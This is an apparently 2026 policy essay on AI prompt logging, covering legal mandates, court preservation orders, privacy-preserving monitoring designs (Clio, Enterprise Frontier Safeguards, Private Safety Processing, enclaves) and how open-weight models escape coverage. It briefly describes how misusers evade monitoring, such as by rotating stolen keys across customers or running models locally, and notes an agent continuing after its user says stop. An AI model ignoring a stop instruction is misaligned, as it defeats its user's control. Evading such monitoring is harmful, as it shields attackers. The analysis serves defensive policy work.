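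Even these rules do not expressly require providers to store the text of every prompt, and the generative AI rules forbid them from unlawfully keeping input that can identify a user. But illegal activity in China includes some political speech, so a logging duty that protects people from fraud elsewhere could expose dissidents there. Whether a mandate is acceptable therefore depends on which offences it covers.

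Many US lawmakers are regulating chatbots, but compulsory prompt logging is clearly not a common aim of their bills. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states. It sorts the requirements of the leading state and federal bills under nineteen headings, such as age checks, content for minors and responses to signs of harm. None of the headings is for keeping conversations, and one is for limits on collecting or sharing data, although a bill could contain a logging clause that fits no heading. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents, but not to log prompts. The Cloud Security Act, the bill in Congress on misuse by foreign adversaries, would allow companies to report suspected misuse but not require them to.

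### What a defensible mandate would need

A legislature that still wanted a mandate would have to write it narrowly enough for the courts and broadly enough to be useful. The following features would give it the best chance:

1. It would name a few catastrophic kinds of misuse, and adding another would take a new vote by the legislature.
2. It would cover every company that serves a sufficiently capable model, including those that host open-weight models, so that customers couldn't avoid it by choosing a different host.
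3. It would require account details and token counts for all use, but text only for flagged requests.
4. It would accept logs that the customer holds, as long as the provider's software can check them and the customer can't secretly alter them. It would not require anyone to weaken encryption.
5. Investigators would need a warrant for text, and courts would have to exclude evidence of crimes outside the list.
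6. Companies would delete the records automatically on a fixed date unless a court ordered them to preserve particular ones.
7. An independent body would inspect the system and publish how many flags were correct, and people could sue over misuse of their records.
8. The law would expire after, say, three years unless the legislature renewed it.

The expiry date would also produce evidence that is missing today. Companies that wanted the law renewed would have a reason to show how many attacks they had caught only because of the records, since the law would lapse if they couldn't.

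The list leaves out a duty to scan because of the risk to prosecutions, so the law would have to encourage voluntary scanning, for example by protecting companies from lawsuits when they report in good faith. If too few companies scanned, the legislature could try requiring scans for biological weapons alone and defend that requirement as comparable to airport screening.

The hardest choice is what to do about unflagged text. Anthropic's argument for keeping it is serious, because a classifier may not recognise an attack until long after it began. But requiring providers to store everyone's text is the part of a mandate most likely to fail in Europe, and after *Chatrie* it would also be riskier in the US. One compromise is to borrow the quick freeze. When software flags a request, the provider would have to preserve whatever it still holds from that account and everything the account sends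 in the next 30 days. In the earlier example, a thief asks forty harmless-looking questions about a retailer's network before one raises a flag. A provider that deletes text immediately would lose those forty questions but keep everything the thief asked in the 30 days after the flag.

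## Limiting who can read the records

Even if a provider keeps a log only to detect misuse, other people will want to read it. Someone suing the provider can ask a court for it, police can get a warrant, thieves can break in, and an employee can use it to look up a former partner. Several designs are meant to still detect misuse while reducing what any of these people could get.

### The New York Times preservation order

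The *New York Times* sued OpenAI in 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers brought similar claims. They wanted ChatGPT's past answers as evidence that it reproduced their work. OpenAI normally deletes a chat within 30 days of the user erasing it, and the publishers argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall were especially likely to erase their chats.

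On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without zero data retention. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the versions for large organisations and universities, were exempt. One user tried to intervene and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Judge Wang replied that keeping documents for a lawsuit is not mass surveillance. OpenAI also objected, and lost in June.

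The two sides later agreed to end the preservation requirement, and from September 26, 2025, OpenAI could delete new chats on its usual schedule. It still had to keep what it had set aside during the previous four and a half months.

A separate order did more to expose users' conversations. In November 2025, Judge Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The conversations dated from December 2022 to November 2024, before the preservation order. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99% of them had nothing to do with the case, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. A district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

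Removing names may not hide who wrote something. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million search queries with users' names replaced by numbers, and reporters from the *New York Times* identified a woman in Georgia from her searches. The risk with the ChatGPT sample is smaller because a court order limits who may read it, whereas AOL put its data on the open internet. However, people tell a chatbot much more than they type into a search engine.

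The case shows that a retention window gives users little assurance. OpenAI had promised to remove deleted chats within 30 days, but a dispute about newspaper articles suspended that promise for millions of people who were not involved in it.

### Police, thieves and insiders

In October 2025, Forbes reported the first publicly known US warrant for ChatGPT records. An undercover agent had been talking online to a suspected administrator of child abuse websites. The suspect mentioned using ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts, including one about Sherlock Holmes meeting a *Star Trek* character. Investigators asked OpenAI for information about whoever had typed the prompts, but they identified the suspect from details he had given the agent about his life.

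Police use such a warrant to ask who wrote particular words, much as they used the one in *Chatrie* to ask who had been in a particular place. It works well if the words are unusual, but if a thousand people had typed the same question about a poison, the police would get all their names.

Copies of conversations can also exist outside the provider's records, so no logging policy would have changed the outcome of the following two cases. Police investigating damage to cars at a Missouri university in 2025 found an incriminating ChatGPT conversation on a student's phone. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's conversations with Claude about his case.

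Leaks usually result from mistakes rather than break-ins. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that a database belonging to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, was open to anyone on the internet. It held more than a million log entries, including chat histories and secret keys. In March 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. In 2025, search engines listed thousands of ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through a "share" feature without realising how widely they could be seen. OpenAI then withdrew the option that allowed this.

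Insiders can read records without exploiting a bug. US prosecutors found that a Twitter employee had looked up thousands of accounts for Saudi Arabia in 2015, including some that belonged to critics of its government. Police are insiders too when a company gives them direct access to its records. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* mentions that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August 2026 after police abused its data in dozens of cases.

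Shortening the retention window reduces the damage from a single theft roughly in proportion. A thief who copies a 30-day log gets a third as many conversations as one who copies a 90-day log. A shorter window protects much less against an insider, who can copy the log again every month.

### Whether people ask less when someone keeps a record

Records can do harm even if nobody reads them, because people may avoid asking about things they don't want on file. The best-known evidence is a 2016 study by the legal scholar Jonathon Penney of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism. Views of those articles fell by nearly 30% after Edward Snowden revealed in June 2013 how much internet traffic the US government was collecting. Most people who read an encyclopedia entry on car bombs are students or have just watched the news, so nearly all of the lost reading was presumably innocent.

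I'm not sure how far this carries over to AI. Wikipedia's readers were reacting to a national scandal about spies, while a company's 30-day log is described in a help page that few people open. On the other hand, chatbot users often reveal who they are and why they are asking. The 2025 preservation order would make a good natural experiment. OpenAI could compare how often people asked about illness, abortion or debt before and after the news broke, using exempt business users as a rough control group.

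Supporters of monitoring want logging to deter people who are planning crimes. But the most careful people will probably react first. A careful criminal can switch to a model that runs at home, while someone frightened of a violent partner may just stop asking AI for help.

### Restricting the provider's own staff

The simplest safeguard is to leave the log with the provider and limit who may open it, as Anthropic did when it introduced its 30-day rule. This stops casual snooping, and the record of who opened the log should expose a reviewer who looks without a reason, if somebody checks that record.

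But the provider writes these rules and can change them. In June, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* said that reviewers could open a conversation only if it had been flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asked in writing, and that their tools prevented them from exporting, copying or downloading text. A later version gives a flag as one example of when review can happen, and drops the sentence about copying. The restriction on copying may still be in place, but a customer who had relied on that sentence would have no way to tell, which is why many customers prefer limits built into the system.

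### Clio

Anthropic's Clio, which groups similar conversations, takes a different approach. Most of the people who study its results see descriptions of groups and never read a conversation. Anthropic's 2024 paper on Clio describes roughly these steps:

1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into lists of numbers and groups those that are close together.
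3. A model writes a title and description for each group, such as "help with writing cover letters".
4. Clio discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations.
5. Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that could identify someone.

Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 invented chats with known topics. Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. That is a good result for summarising what people do with Claude, but it doesn't measure how well Clio finds misuse, because real misusers try to keep their chats from being grouped under a recognisable topic.

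Clio has still found some misuse, including a network of accounts that used similar prompts to produce search-engine spam, although each conversation looked harmless. It also helped Anthropic find errors in its classifiers, which had, for example, labelled fights in *Dungeons & Dragons* as real violence.

The minimum group size protects privacy but also limits detection. If Clio dropped every group with fewer than 100 accounts (an invented number), the results would omit a fraud ring with 50 accounts, as well as a single person asking about a pathogen. Anthropic can lower the minimum, but then the descriptions start to be about particular people. A group description also doesn't show which account to close. For safety work, authorised staff therefore need a way to trace a group back to its accounts, which restores the access that Clio was meant to reduce.

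So Clio narrows what most employees see. The conversations underneath still exist, and a court could order Anthropic to produce them.

### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is one of the two systems that came out of the 2026 dispute over data retention. It changes where the log is stored, for example when a bank's employees use Claude.

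1. An employee sends a request. EFS doesn't change how Claude behaves, so Claude may still refuse.
2. The prompt and the answer go into the bank's own storage account at Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The bank holds the encryption keys, decides who has access and keeps the record of who looked.
3. Anthropic's software examines a rolling window of this traffic. It looks for attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen the bank's keys to Claude.
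4. If the software finds something, it alerts the bank, and the bank's own staff read the conversations and decide what happened.

Anthropic makes the storage, the encryption keys and the fully automated review separate options, so a customer could keep its own logs and still let Anthropic's reviewers look at flagged text. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing and reading the data.

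Banks wanted this partly because they already have staff cleared to read restricted text. The customer now also has to find people to deal with the alerts, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how far back the software can look, and other accounts differ. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the 30-day requirement stays and only the location changes, while The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies. If a customer could choose to keep text for only one day, EFS would miss the slow attacks that were Anthropic's main reason for wanting a log.

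### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing does much the same job but tells OpenAI more about what it finds.

1. The customer's prompts and answers stay on machines that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing a version in which OpenAI stores them, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.
2. OpenAI's software looks for patterns across related requests, such as someone who repeatedly tests the safeguards or an agent that carries on after its user tells it to stop.
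3. When it finds one, the customer receives the full alert. OpenAI receives only the category and severity.
4. OpenAI uses this signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff can't open the text, even after a flag.
5. The customer investigates in its own systems. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can choose to share the relevant text.

The one exception is that OpenAI keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material, so that staff can check and report them as US law requires.

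The Next Web reports that the early testers included Microsoft and the data company Databricks. OpenAI promised to publish a technical white paper in September 2026, the month the rollout began. The white paper matters because the public description doesn't explain the hardest part, which is how software can read text that nobody at the company that wrote the software can read.

### What the provider's software can still see

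Both designs keep the text away from the provider's employees, but the provider's software has to decrypt it to look for misuse. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* objects that "our employees can't see it" is different from "our systems can't see it." Sholto Douglas of Anthropic described the EFS plan as monitoring through automated systems that Anthropic provides to the customer, so the customer has to trust a program it didn't write.

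A narrow signal limits what can leak. Suppose each alert gave one of eight categories and one of four levels of severity (invented numbers). It could take 32 forms, so it would carry at most 5 bits of information. Nobody could use it to reconstruct a 2,000-token conversation, which contains about 8,000 characters.

The protection depends on who chooses the questions, though. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish about a million possibilities (2²⁰), so a provider that could freely change what its software looked for could learn a great deal from narrow answers. A government might also order the provider to add a category, such as criticism of the government.

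In 2021, Apple announced software that would compare photos on people's phones with known images of child abuse before upload. Security researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other pictures, and Apple dropped the plan the next year. A bank could reduce the same risk by insisting on a fixed list of categories and on notice before any change, but it would still need a way to check that the monitoring software matched the list.

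### When the customer is the criminal

EFS works best when the customer is honest and someone else is abusing its account. If a thief steals a bank's key, or one of the bank's employees uses Claude to plan a fraud, the bank will want to read the alert.

Letting customers review their own alerts works badly if the customer is the one misusing the AI. A front company for a hacking group would see an alert about a possible cyberattack and carry on, perhaps more carefully. This risk is realistic. The platform that gave life scientists access to Claude from unsupported countries used a service with zero data retention, and its operator would have been very unlikely to report itself.

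Anthropic's live classifiers can still block single requests, and it keeps their results even for ZDR customers. Anthropic also decides who is eligible for special terms, so a new company with no history may not get them. But Anthropic describes EFS as sending the flags about longer patterns to the customer, without saying whether Anthropic also gets a copy. OpenAI's design is better on this point, since OpenAI learns the category and severity and can close the account without the customer's agreement.

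A dishonest customer could also tamper with the log. There is a standard defence, although neither company has said that it uses it. Each time the software stores a new piece of text, it computes a short fingerprint from that text and the previous fingerprint:

new fingerprint = H(previous fingerprint, new text)

Here H is a hash function, which turns any input into a short string, or fingerprint, that is practically impossible to produce from a different input. The provider keeps only the latest fingerprint, a few dozen bytes. If the customer later changed or removed an old message, recomputing the chain would give a different fingerprint. The provider would then know that someone had altered the log, but not what the original message said. A law that accepted logs held by customers would need a check like this.

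### Attacks spread over several customers

Moving logs into each customer's cloud also makes it harder to link logs from different customers. One hacker in Anthropic's 2026 report rotated among stolen keys for a month. If those keys belonged to ten companies, each company would hold only part of the evidence.

The earlier example with invented scores gives an idea of the loss. An attacker who sends 100 requests from one account had a 46% chance of being caught, and each of ten unlinked accounts had a 1.6% chance. If ten companies each check their own log, the chance that at least one of them sees an alert is

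1 − (1 − 0.016)¹⁰ ≈ 15%

Even then, that company would see a small oddity and might dismiss it. To recover the 46%, someone would have to add up weak scores from all ten companies, including scores too low to cause an alert, and work out that they belong together. The provider could do this if the software reported a score for every account, with no text. The software would then be reporting more than either company has described, so customers would have somewhat less privacy. Anthropic says that detection has to connect activity across accounts, but doesn't explain in its announcement whether EFS can do so across different customers.

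### False alarms that nobody can read

Human reviewers clear innocent people as well as catching misuse. In the earlier hypothetical example, three automatic stages cut a million false flags a day to 100 and left 80 true ones. Four people could read those 180 conversations and decide which were misuse.

Suppose instead that the provider receives 180 alerts labelled "cyberattack, severe" and can't read any of the text behind them. It could suspend every customer involved, including 100 innocent ones, or suspend nobody and let 80 attacks continue. Asking the customers wouldn't settle it, because the guilty ones would lie. OpenAI's appeal process helps, because innocent customers can show the text that clears them. But it makes customers prove their innocence, and they may have promised their own clients never to share the text.

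Sanchit Vir Gogia, the Greyhound Research analyst, says in CBINEWS that OpenAI's design gives the provider the alert but leaves the case with the customer, who then has to do just as much investigating as the provider would have. A large bank can do this work, but a ten-person company probably has nobody who can tell a real attack from a false alarm.

### Courts and independent checks

Moving the log to the customer only partly protects it from lawsuits against the provider. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has said whether someone suing it could obtain logs stored on a customer's servers. US courts can require a party to produce documents it controls, even if someone else stores them. A plaintiff could argue that software that reads the log every day gives the provider control. The provider would answer that it has no keys and can't extract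 the text. Either way, a court could order the customer to produce its own log, which wouldn't exist under the older kind of ZDR.

The same article found in September 2026 that neither company had published an independent audit of its design or the criteria its software uses to identify attacks. For now, customers mostly have to rely on the companies' descriptions. The banks that helped design EFS worked out with Anthropic who could see what. This gives some reassurance, but the banks were advising on a product they wanted to buy, and their published comments don't include a test of whether the monitoring catches attacks.

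Outside assessment is becoming more common. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Private Safety Processing would be a good subject for them. A useful test would involve planting staged attacks in a volunteer customer's traffic to see how many the software finds, and having someone at OpenAI act as a hostile insider and try to get the text out.

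### Confidential computing

Confidential computing could replace some of this trust with hardware. It processes data in a protected part of a chip, often called an enclave, which encrypts its memory so that the machine's owner sees only scrambled data. The user also needs to know what software is running in there, and the chip can prove this through a process called remote attestation:

1. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
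2. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program that experts have inspected.
4. If they match, the device sends the prompt, encrypted so that only this enclave can read it.

How this affects monitoring depends on the program inside. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 to answer requests from iPhones, deletes all the data from a request after replying and gives Apple's staff no way to see it. A provider that ran a very strong model this way, with no classifier inside, would see only metadata.

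The alternative is to put an agreed classifier inside the enclave with the model. The classifier could refuse a request or send out only a category and a severity, and attestation would let the user confirm that nothing else gets out. It could also keep an encrypted log that only the same approved program can open. It could then compare requests over 30 days without the provider, the cloud company or a thief being able to read them. A court could order the provider to hand over the log, but the provider could not decrypt it.

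In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali similarly argues that encryption and attestation can strengthen both privacy and safety. Tetali leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure and so has a stake in the argument, but openly acknowledges unsolved problems, including appeals, incidents and software updates.

The classifier is hard to update quickly because any change to it changes its hash, so somebody has to inspect and approve the new version. A provider that discovers a new attack method, however, wants to update within hours. Publishing the classifier for anyone to inspect would help attackers too, just as a copy of Rahman and Tajdari's training detector helped their imagined evader. A reasonable compromise would be for independent auditors to examine the classifier in private and publish only the hash of the version they approved.

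Incidents are harder to investigate when the records are in an enclave. Anthropic's contractors used its models without biological classifiers for eleven months. The company later ran a new check over the stored text, and staff read the 62 transcripts that remained. An enclave could run a new check like this if the auditors approved it, but staff could read the remaining transcripts only if the enclave's rules already allowed it, for example when an auditor and the provider combine two halves of a key.

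The hardware can also fail. In October 2025, researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted the secret keys used for attestation on recent Intel systems, and signing keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine on AMD systems. Someone with an attestation key can make an ordinary machine look like an enclave. The attack requires physical access to the server. Most hackers don't have that, but the company that runs the data centre does, and it is one of the parties the enclave is supposed to keep out. Confidential computing should therefore protect users well against a curious employee or a stolen backup, but less well if the operator, or a government with power over it, is willing to open the machine.

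### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption goes further and lets a computer work on data without ever decrypting it. A toy version shows the idea. A user who wants a server to add 5 and 7 without seeing them adds secret numbers first, say 1,000 and 2,000, and sends 1,005 and 2,007. The server returns 3,012. The user subtracts 3,000 and gets 12. Real schemes also handle multiplication, which a language model needs, and satisfy

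decrypt(f(encrypt(prompt))) = f(prompt)

where *f* is the model. The provider runs the model on scrambled text and sends back a scrambled answer that only the user can read.

These schemes often slow a computation by a factor of thousands or more. At a thousandfold slowdown, an answer that normally takes five seconds would take well over an hour.

Speed may improve, but the provider still couldn't read the results of its own monitoring. It can also run a classifier on the encrypted prompt, but the verdict comes out encrypted with the user's key, so the provider would have to ask the user whether the request was dangerous. Cryptographers can make the user prove that they decrypted the verdict honestly, and the provider could withhold the model's answer until it received the proof. This would let the provider refuse dangerous requests again, but it would take even more computation and wouldn't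 give anyone a conversation to investigate afterwards.

### Comparing the designs

The table assumes that each design works as its makers intend. In every row except the last two, a court or thief could also read the text by getting it from whoever holds it.

| Design | Misuse it can detect | Who can read stored text |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day log at the provider | Single requests and patterns | The provider's approved reviewers |
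| Clio | Patterns shared by many accounts | Most staff see only summaries, but the log underneath remains |
| ZDR with live classifiers | Single requests | Nobody, apart from narrow exceptions such as suspected child abuse images |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Single requests, and patterns in a customer's traffic | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | The same, and OpenAI learns the category and severity | The customer |
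| Confidential computing with an agreed classifier | Whatever the classifier can recognise, including patterns if the enclave keeps a log | Nobody outside the enclave |
| Confidential computing or homomorphic encryption without a classifier | Only what metadata reveals | The user |

Either of the two new commercial systems is clearly better for a bank than a log kept by the provider, as long as the bank is honest and has people to read the alerts. Neither would suit someone who uses a chatbot at home, because a person planning a shooting can't be trusted to review the alert about it, and an innocent person has no security team. The Next Web notes that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ChatGPT's consumer plans.

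An enclave with an agreed classifier fits consumers better, because it doesn't rely on the user to investigate anything. Somebody would still have to read the few conversations that might justify calling the police. The enclave could release those to a small group of reviewers, perhaps outside the company, and publish how many it released. If the count jumped from 200 in one quarter to 20,000 in the next, the public would know that someone had changed the rules, even though it couldn't read the conversations.

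## Estimating how much use escapes as models get cheaper to run

A provider can find and act on misuse only if it passes through the provider's machines. Coverage is the share of harmful AI use that goes through systems where somebody would log and examine it. Nobody has measured coverage, but it has probably been falling, because anyone can now download models that are only months behind the best closed ones.

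### Coverage as a ceiling

The share of harmful use that a logging scheme finds is a product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of harmful use runs on providers that keep logs, that these providers still have 80% of those records when somebody looks, and that they recognise 40% of the misuse in them:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16

The scheme finds 16% of harmful use. If the providers doubled their recognition rate, it would find 32%. If they recognised everything that reached them and never lost a record, it would find 50%, because the other half never reaches them. If only a quarter of harmful use reached them, they would have to double their recognition rate to get back to 16%.

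The average also doesn't show which groups escape. Suppose 1,000 groups misuse AI, of which 900 are careless and 100 are careful. If 495 of the careless groups and five of the careful ones use a provider that logs, coverage is still 50%. The scheme still finds 160 groups, but about 158 of them are careless. If the careful groups cause half of the damage, the groups found cause less than 10% of it.

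Skilled attackers don't always avoid logs, though. Chinese and Russian state-linked groups ran espionage campaigns through Claude, and Anthropic eventually found them. They presumably accepted the risk of being caught because they wanted a strong model. How many such groups keep using logged models depends on how good the alternatives are.

### Ways out of coverage

Most people who use open-weight models pay a company to host them, and that company can read the text, so much of this use can still be logged. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a single host, Fireworks, handles more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API in late March. A logging law that exempted such hosts would miss a lot of open-weight use.

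Use escapes monitoring when someone rents a server and installs the model on it, because the compute provider keeps billing records but doesn't see the prompts or outputs. At an assumed $3 per chip per hour, a server with eight chips costs $24 an hour, or about $17,000 a month. A successful fraud ring could pay that, and a person with one dangerous question could rent the server for an hour or two.

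A model run on the user's own hardware leaves no records with any AI company, and Ansari treats such use as a limit on what commercial providers can monitor. Governments also cannot undo a model's release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that people can keep copying and running a model after its release and can remove its safeguards. A government could still try to stop the next release, but Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it.

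The remaining way to avoid monitoring is to use a host in another country. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) estimate in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. An American law would therefore cover most of the world's AI chips. That would help with monitoring huge training runs, but much less with detecting misuse, because an attacker needs only eight of the millions of chips elsewhere. A foreign host could even advertise that it keeps no logs, as some VPN companies do. Chinese law requires hosts to keep certain logs, but British police are unlikely to get them.

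On November 24, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that use AI. The attackers rely on "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that guide AI agents through a break-in, which security testers originally built for their own work. According to the agency, attacks are getting cheaper because attackers have these frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

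Monitoring doesn't cover attackers who run an open model privately, but it usually covers those who buy access from an illegal reseller, because their requests still reach a model provider, though under someone else's name. The NCSC didn't publish how many attackers use each method, so its finding can't be used to calculate coverage. It does show that criminals are already using open models, which until recently was mostly a prediction.

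According to the same report, the frameworks are noisy, so the victim's own security tools can often detect them, whichever model they use. The NCSC warns that quieter frameworks may follow.

### The memory a large model needs

Memory decides which machines can run a model at a useful speed. Engineers often compress a finished model by storing each parameter in four bits, half a byte, at a small cost in quality. For a trillion parameters this takes

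10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

A server with eight H200 chips has 8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold the model and leave more than half free for users' conversations. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes, so it would take sixteen of them to hold the parameters alone.

The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is bigger still, with 3 trillion parameters (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At four bits each, the parameters fill 1,500 gigabytes, which is too much for the eight-chip server. Running the model would take two such servers or one with newer chips. This helps monitoring coverage, because almost no home could run the strongest open model.

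But a patient person could run a trillion-parameter model without a graphics card by keeping it in a workstation's ordinary memory, which is slower but costs much less per gigabyte. Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token, which is 25 gigabytes at four bits per parameter, and the workstation reads 100 gigabytes a second. It could write about four tokens a second, so a 2,000-token answer would take a little over eight minutes. That would be far too slow for an agent that has to probe a network all night, but tolerable for someone asking a question about a pathogen.

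### How far open models lag behind

Measurements put open models months behind the leading closed models, though the exact gap depends on what people measure and how they count. The size of the gap matters because hardly any serious misuser would bother with open models that were ten years behind.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a public closed model first scored as high as a given open model on a general index of ability. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

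The gap on the day the weights came out is a better number for coverage, since it measures how long only a closed model offered this level of ability. For Kimi it was 64 days. The other 29 days have passed since then, and that count will keep growing until someone releases a better open model, even though anyone can already download Kimi.

Open models are further behind on hacking. Barry compares models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In October, the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

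GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, was released in June 2026. AISI tested it on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated networks that a model has to break into by itself. On the short tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On one network with 32 steps and about 20 machines, which would take a human expert around 20 hours, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The lag was therefore four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

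A later test, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), found that Kimi matched Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three harder networks. Kimi's weights came out on November 4, so the open model was about five months behind on long attacks, compared with 64 days on general ability.

Epoch AI's general index shows an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla found a lag of 4.4 months using the length of tasks that models can finish.

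Fewer people have studied which models a home computer can run. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated, on a page preserved by Longterm Wiki, that one RTX 5090 graphics card could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier, counting models of up to 40 billion parameters. The estimate is more than a year old, and I wouldn't assume it still holds now that the best open models have trillions of parameters.

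| What the researchers compared | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro on release (Raschka) | 64 days |
| General ability, average from January 2026 (Epoch AI) | 4 months |
| Length of task (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking, mid-2026 (AISI) | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| General ability on one gaming card, August 2025 (Longterm Wiki) | 6 to 12 months |

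The real lags may be longer. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, on purpose or by accident. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about small models. A criminal's task is more like a private test, because no one has trained a model on that victim's network.

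On the other hand, AISI didn't try very hard to get the best out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

There is less evidence on biology. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports an evaluation by SaferAI, a nonprofit, which found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models in both biology and hacking. GLM-5.2 refused none of the dangerous tasks SaferAI set.

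### What falling prices do to coverage

The cost of getting a given result from AI is falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks and found that it has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found a slower rate on other benchmarks, five- to tenfold a year. A job that costs $1,000 today would cost $77 in a year at Roodman's rate and $200 at a fivefold rate.

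A lower price for the same result doesn't always mean that people can run a model at home. *The Price of Progress* attributes falling prices to competition as well as to better hardware and algorithms. If a host cuts its profit margin, its customers pay less, but the model needs as many chips as before. Use can move from data centres to personal computers when a small model can do what previously required a large one.

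Open models are often cheaper too. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model. Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimated the cost at $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model was clearly worse at the task, but some users may accept that because about seventy attempts with it cost as much as one with Claude.

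Falling prices also give hosts more reason to skimp on screening. Kimi's input costs $2 per million tokens (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*), so screening it with the $0.05 classifier from the earlier example would take 2.5% of that price. If the price of such a model fell 13-fold and the classifier's stayed the same, the share would rise to about a third. This is close to a worst case, because classifiers should get cheaper too.

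### Monitoring as a way to buy time

The main argument for logging use of a dangerous ability now, even if unlogged models will have it within months, is that those months are valuable.

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained why there is a delay between the largest developers reaching an ability and others getting it. When computing gets cheaper and algorithms improve, more people can afford a model of a given ability, which they call the access effect. Everyone also gets more ability for the same money, which they call the performance effect, so the developers with the biggest budgets can stay ahead. New dangers therefore tend to appear first at a few large companies, which can study them and warn others before the ability spreads.

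In 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner named this interval the "adaptation buffer". She doubts that governments can permanently keep an ability from spreading, because the controls would have to become more and more intrusive as the cost of reaching it fell. She argues that they should use the interval to prepare instead. AISI similarly describes it as time for network defenders to prepare.

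Open models would lag behind closed ones by just as much without monitoring. But monitoring can stop attackers from using the closed model in the months before open models catch up, so that defenders can use the new ability while it is mostly unavailable to attackers.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete software attacks without human help. Anthropic gave it only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 security holes in important software. In August Zhipu released GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that this model was also good at building complete attacks. Simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100% of the time.

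The defenders had a lead of about four months. This was a success for the strategy of giving defenders time, but it is only weak evidence for logging, because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from criminals by choosing who could use it. The defenders' lead would have been less exclusive if anyone could have bought access to the model, even with logs and classifiers to catch abusers.

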